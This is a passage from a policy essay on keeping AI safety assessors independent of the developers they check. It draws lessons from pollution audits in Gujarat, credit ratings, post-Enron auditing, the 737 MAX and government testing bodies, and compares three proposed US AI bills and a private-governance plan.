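Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter from their boilers. When engineers re-measured, 59% of readings exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

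The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while re-checks found only 14% in that range.

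The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to nearly a half. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

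In Gujarat, accurate audits helped where the pollution board was willing to act on them. The fines under California's SB 53 are small for a large developer, so an honest audit there might change less than the Gujarat audits did among the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They also explain why each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee they couldn't afford to do the work. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and very tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

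Gujarat adopted only part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the study, says the board approved the reforms in 2012 but waited until 2015 for a court's permission. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to re-measure. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept their old rules.

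### An AI version of the audit scheme

A regulator could keep a list of qualified assessors, assign one to each developer, pay the assessors from a levy on all developers, and hire a second team to repeat some of the tests. The law would also have to guarantee access to the models, because an assessor can't do much if the developer decides what the assessor may see.

The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. Engineers who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two teams testing whether a model can help build a weapon may disagree because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. A bonus for matching the second team's result could then reward both teams for running the same easy tests. Rewarding assessors for finding dangerous abilities that others had missed would make more sense, though it could encourage exaggeration.

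There are also far fewer AI assessors than pollution auditors. A random choice among four or five organisations is fairly predictable, and some of them may already work for the developer. An assessor also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in cases like this, such as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books.

Assessors in such a scheme would depend on the regulator for their work. They would have less reason to please a developer, but they might hesitate to report that the regulator had approved an unsafe model.

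### Who should pay for a credit rating?

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between these dates to measure how the payer affected ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

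The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category, and it may not have made the ratings worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that ratings from agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to ratings from agencies paid by investors, possibly because issuers told more to agencies they were paying. AI developers might likewise be more open with assessors they chose.

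More recent evidence is less favourable to the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a downgrade to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the cost of a downgrade reduced the chance of one by about a quarter, although the borrower's costs shouldn't affect the decisions of an agency that cares only about accuracy. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

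The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the bias, because they charged more interest where the bias was likely to be worse. They also sold those loans on more often. The mutual funds and other investors who bought them did not demand the same compensation. People with little technical knowledge who rely on an AI safety certificate would be in a similar position to those buyers.

The credit rating agencies S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over ratings they had inflated before the 2008 financial crisis, and promised that business concerns would not affect their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias weakened afterwards.

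Having investors pay for credit ratings again would create a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that agencies paid by investors favour the positions those clients hold, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors limits this. If large business customers paid for AI assessments, the assessors might similarly focus on those customers' concerns, such as reliability, and neglect dangers that mainly affect other people.

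In 2010 Congress instructed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to stop issuers from choosing who first rates certain complex financial products, an approach close to the Gujarat scheme (U.S. Code, 2010). The SEC had to set up a specified system for assigning rating agencies unless it found an alternative that served investors better. In its December 2012 study, the SEC warned that issuers could still hire another agency for a second, more favorable rating, and that some agencies might refuse to take part. According to the law firm Orrick, the study recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in 2013 but did not then adopt an assignment system.

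An AI law could deal with the first problem by requiring developers to publish the assigned assessment wherever they advertise another one. The second problem is harder to solve while there are so few assessors.

### Auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

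The company still pays its auditor, though. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC supported forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The act instead requires an audit firm to change the partner in charge of an audit every five years, and the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Like the act, the White House accord on AI gives a committee of the board a role, but it has no public inspector of the auditors.

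An inspector would be useful but fairly expensive. The accounting board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, mostly from fees on listed companies. Audit firms also tried to influence it. KPMG, one of the largest, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle the resulting charges. An AI regulator that re-checked assessments would likewise have to guard its inspection plans, especially from departing staff.

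### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Regulators who lack staff sometimes let a company's employees do the checking for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades, and since 2009 it has let large manufacturers choose and manage the employees who act on its behalf. These employees have a legal duty to apply the FAA's rules, but the manufacturer pays them and decides on their promotions. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

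Boeing added software to the aircraft that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far the software could move the tail, but key FAA officials did not learn the full significance of the change. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

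The House transportation committee's final report in September 2020 blamed Boeing's concealment of information, conflicts of interest among its authorised employees, and weak FAA oversight. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied perceived undue pressure. Conflict-of-interest rules about shares or gifts wouldn't have removed this pressure, which came from Boeing's schedule and costs.

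Delegation has a better record than these crashes alone suggest, since flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Congress kept the system but tightened it in 2020, requiring the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who do the delegated work and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

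AI developers' safety teams have less independence than Boeing's authorised employees did, because they usually owe no duty to a regulator. A law could create such a duty and let employees report directly to the government. But the regulator would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a small change to a product had made an earlier approval meaningless. In AI, such a change could be a new training method or a tool that lets an existing model act for longer without supervision.

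### Government testing bodies

The government could rely less on developers by testing the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one proposal for federal testing before release, points out that such a requirement binds developers only as far as the testing agency can keep up with them. It also questions the plan to build an industry of private assessors from scratch. There are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent.

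Britain has gone further than the United States in building this capacity. In 2023 it set up a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, which has since become the AI Security Institute. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It had also hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though its advertised salaries reached only about £145,000, far below what leading developers can pay. These hires are good evidence that a government can attract experts when the work is interesting and they can move quickly.

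The American testing centre, CAISI, started with much less money. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, a fifth of what the two AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 primaries. Also in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the predecessor test their models before and after release.

Both bodies began by relying on such voluntary agreements. A developer that can withdraw access has some influence over what the testers do, even if it never threatens to withdraw it. More money wouldn't remove this influence, so a law would have to require developers to share their own test results and give access to their models, including versions without the usual safeguards. The government would also need its own secure computers. Otherwise, it would have to run its tests on the developer's machines.

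The staff would depend on the government instead of on developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft bill, explains that the draft would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. This would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but a director whom the secretary can replace may be reluctant to fail a model that the White House likes. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish test results would reduce this pressure more than another rule about owning shares.

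### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Even a regulator with its own experts may hear mostly from the companies it regulates. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called tripartism. It gives a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator sees, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the power to take the company to court under the law the regulator enforces if the regulator won't.

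Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to cooperate with companies that behave well, because cooperation is cheaper than constant litigation and often works better. But a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years may grow too close. If a public interest group also takes part, the company has to win over two organisations instead of one, and the group can punish a violation that a captured regulator ignores. Some of this already exists in other fields. The US Clean Water Act, for example, lets citizens sue polluters when the government has not acted.

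An AI regulator could let such a group read developers' risk reports, question a proposed threshold and appeal against a decision to approve a model. Civil society groups cite evidence in their public comments, so such a group could probably bring knowledge as well as opinions. It would need money for technical staff, and everyone involved would need safeguards for secrets about weapons or cyberattacks. Negotiations would probably take longer too.

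Choosing the group would be contentious, since an organisation worried about catastrophe and one worried about discrimination may want quite different rules. Ayres and Braithwaite would make the position contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that has become too close to the industry or too extreme. That helps only if the rivals have independent funding. Anthropic's donation to a nonprofit associated with Public First shows how a developer could end up funding the group meant to act as a check on it. A public grant would avoid this, but the group would then depend on the legislature to renew the grant.

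### Campaign vouchers in Seattle

US courts protect independent election spending, so reformers have tried adding other sources of campaign money instead of banning that spending. Seattle voters approved a voucher scheme in 2015, and residents first used it in 2017. Each eligible resident gets four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who accept them must agree to limits on their spending and on the private contributions they take. A property tax raising about $3 million a year funded the scheme for its first ten years, and voters renewed it in 2025.

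Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022), in *The effects of public campaign funding*, compared Seattle's council elections with those in other cities in Washington and California. They estimated that vouchers raised the number of donors by about 350%, total contributions by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%. Incumbents did worse. Private donations fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Vouchers clearly gave candidates another source of money, but there is less evidence that they displaced private donations.

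The vouchers also didn't stop outside spending. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's political committee for the council elections. Most of the candidates the committee supported lost, perhaps because voucher money helped their opponents compete or because Amazon's donation angered voters.

With similar funding, a member of Congress could ignore the prospect of developers' donations more easily than the threat of a hostile super PAC. To match the $21.3 million that the AI networks spent on Alex Bores's primary, a candidate would need full sets of vouchers from more than 200,000 people. A national scheme would also be expensive. If 5% of about 260 million adults each used $100 in vouchers, it would cost $1.3 billion per election, before administration.

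Only about 3% to 8% of eligible Seattle residents have used their vouchers in each election. Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resembled the electorate more closely than cash donors did, but were still older, richer and more likely to be white than voters overall. Candidates also come to rely on the campaigners and organisations that are good at collecting vouchers. Even so, the voucher system is closer to Lessig's ideal of dependence on the people alone than a system funded by a few hundred large donors.

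### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and how much authority the government has over the result.

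| Proposal | Who tests | Government's power | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it creates or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Reliance on developers' own accounts of their tests | Reliance on the verifiers, and on standards written outside government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve a model before release | Developers' control over when to release | Reliance on the verifiers |
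| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Reliance on developers for both standards and test results | Reliance on the agency's staff and the commerce secretary |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with support from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Developers would then have needed to persuade only the federal government. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a state could still act if the federal regulator became too close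 to the industry.

FRONTIER's verifiers could end up like the credit-rating agencies. In a statement on the original bill, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the AI policy organisation Fathom, says he wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results. If developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers will compete for developers' business, and some may do so by being lenient. The same applies to MONITOR, although a federal official would at least have to approve the release. Random assignment and pooled fees would fit into either bill with few other changes.

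The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in replacing what developers now supply. Its evaluators would test models both before companies use them internally and before they release them to the public. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give developers a reason to find problems that the evaluators miss.

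That approach needs the most skilled staff, and it puts them inside the companies. Bank regulators have had trouble with this. In 2009 a confidential review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Moving evaluators between developers every couple of years would reduce the risk, though the agency would lose some knowledge of a company's systems with each move. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, but the agency would need much of that time to hire people. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, before the agency had hired most of its experts.

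All three proposals put the regulator in a department whose main job is to promote American business. A developer that couldn't persuade the evaluators could still appeal to the secretary, or to the president who appointed the secretary. An independent commission would give some protection against this, although recent presidents have also tried to control such commissions. None of the proposals deals with campaign money. Hashim and colleagues also describe no formal seat for public-interest groups in any of them.

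### Competing private regulators

Some people who worry about capture think a stronger central regulator would make it worse. Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House and then joined OpenAI, proposes an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could join one or remain under the ordinary law. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

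Ball's practical argument is that developers update models almost weekly, so rules based on a particular model's features soon miss the most capable ones. Many existing thresholds, for example, would have missed models whose reasoning developers had greatly improved with further training. Ball would therefore regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model, but he doubts that a government agency could adapt quickly enough even to do this.

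The political argument is that a single regulator gives companies one institution to capture and gives officials too much control over an important technology. With several private bodies, a bad standard would affect only some developers, and a better one could spread. Nobody yet knows the best way to test frontier models, so trying different methods at once has some merit. The plan would also be cheaper for taxpayers than SAFE's government evaluators, at least until misuse caused harm for which the victims couldn't recover damages in court.

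Evidence from auditing and credit ratings is a serious problem for this plan. In Gujarat, auditors competed until the price of an audit fell below the cost of measuring pollution. Herpfer and Maturana cite research in which S&P's and Moody's ratings got worse after a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. Competition improves a service when the customer wants it to be good, but a developer that chooses its own regulator may want an easy one.

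Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", and the government could withdraw authorisation from a lax body. But officials would need enough expertise to recognise laxity, and Ball assumes a central regulator would struggle to get that expertise. Overseeing a few private bodies might still take less of it than testing every model.

The legal protection is the other weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties real consequences. Ball's exemption is narrower, since it covers only misuse by customers, but misuse includes some of the worst cases, such as someone using a model to help make a weapon. A certificate from a lenient body would then fail to prevent the harm and also block the lawsuit afterwards.

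A licensing law could keep the competing bodies but stop developers from choosing among them, as Gujarat stopped firms from choosing their auditors. The bodies could still try different methods, and the government could compare their results by having one repeat another's tests. Developers would be less likely to join voluntarily if they couldn't choose their regulator, so membership would probably have to be compulsory.
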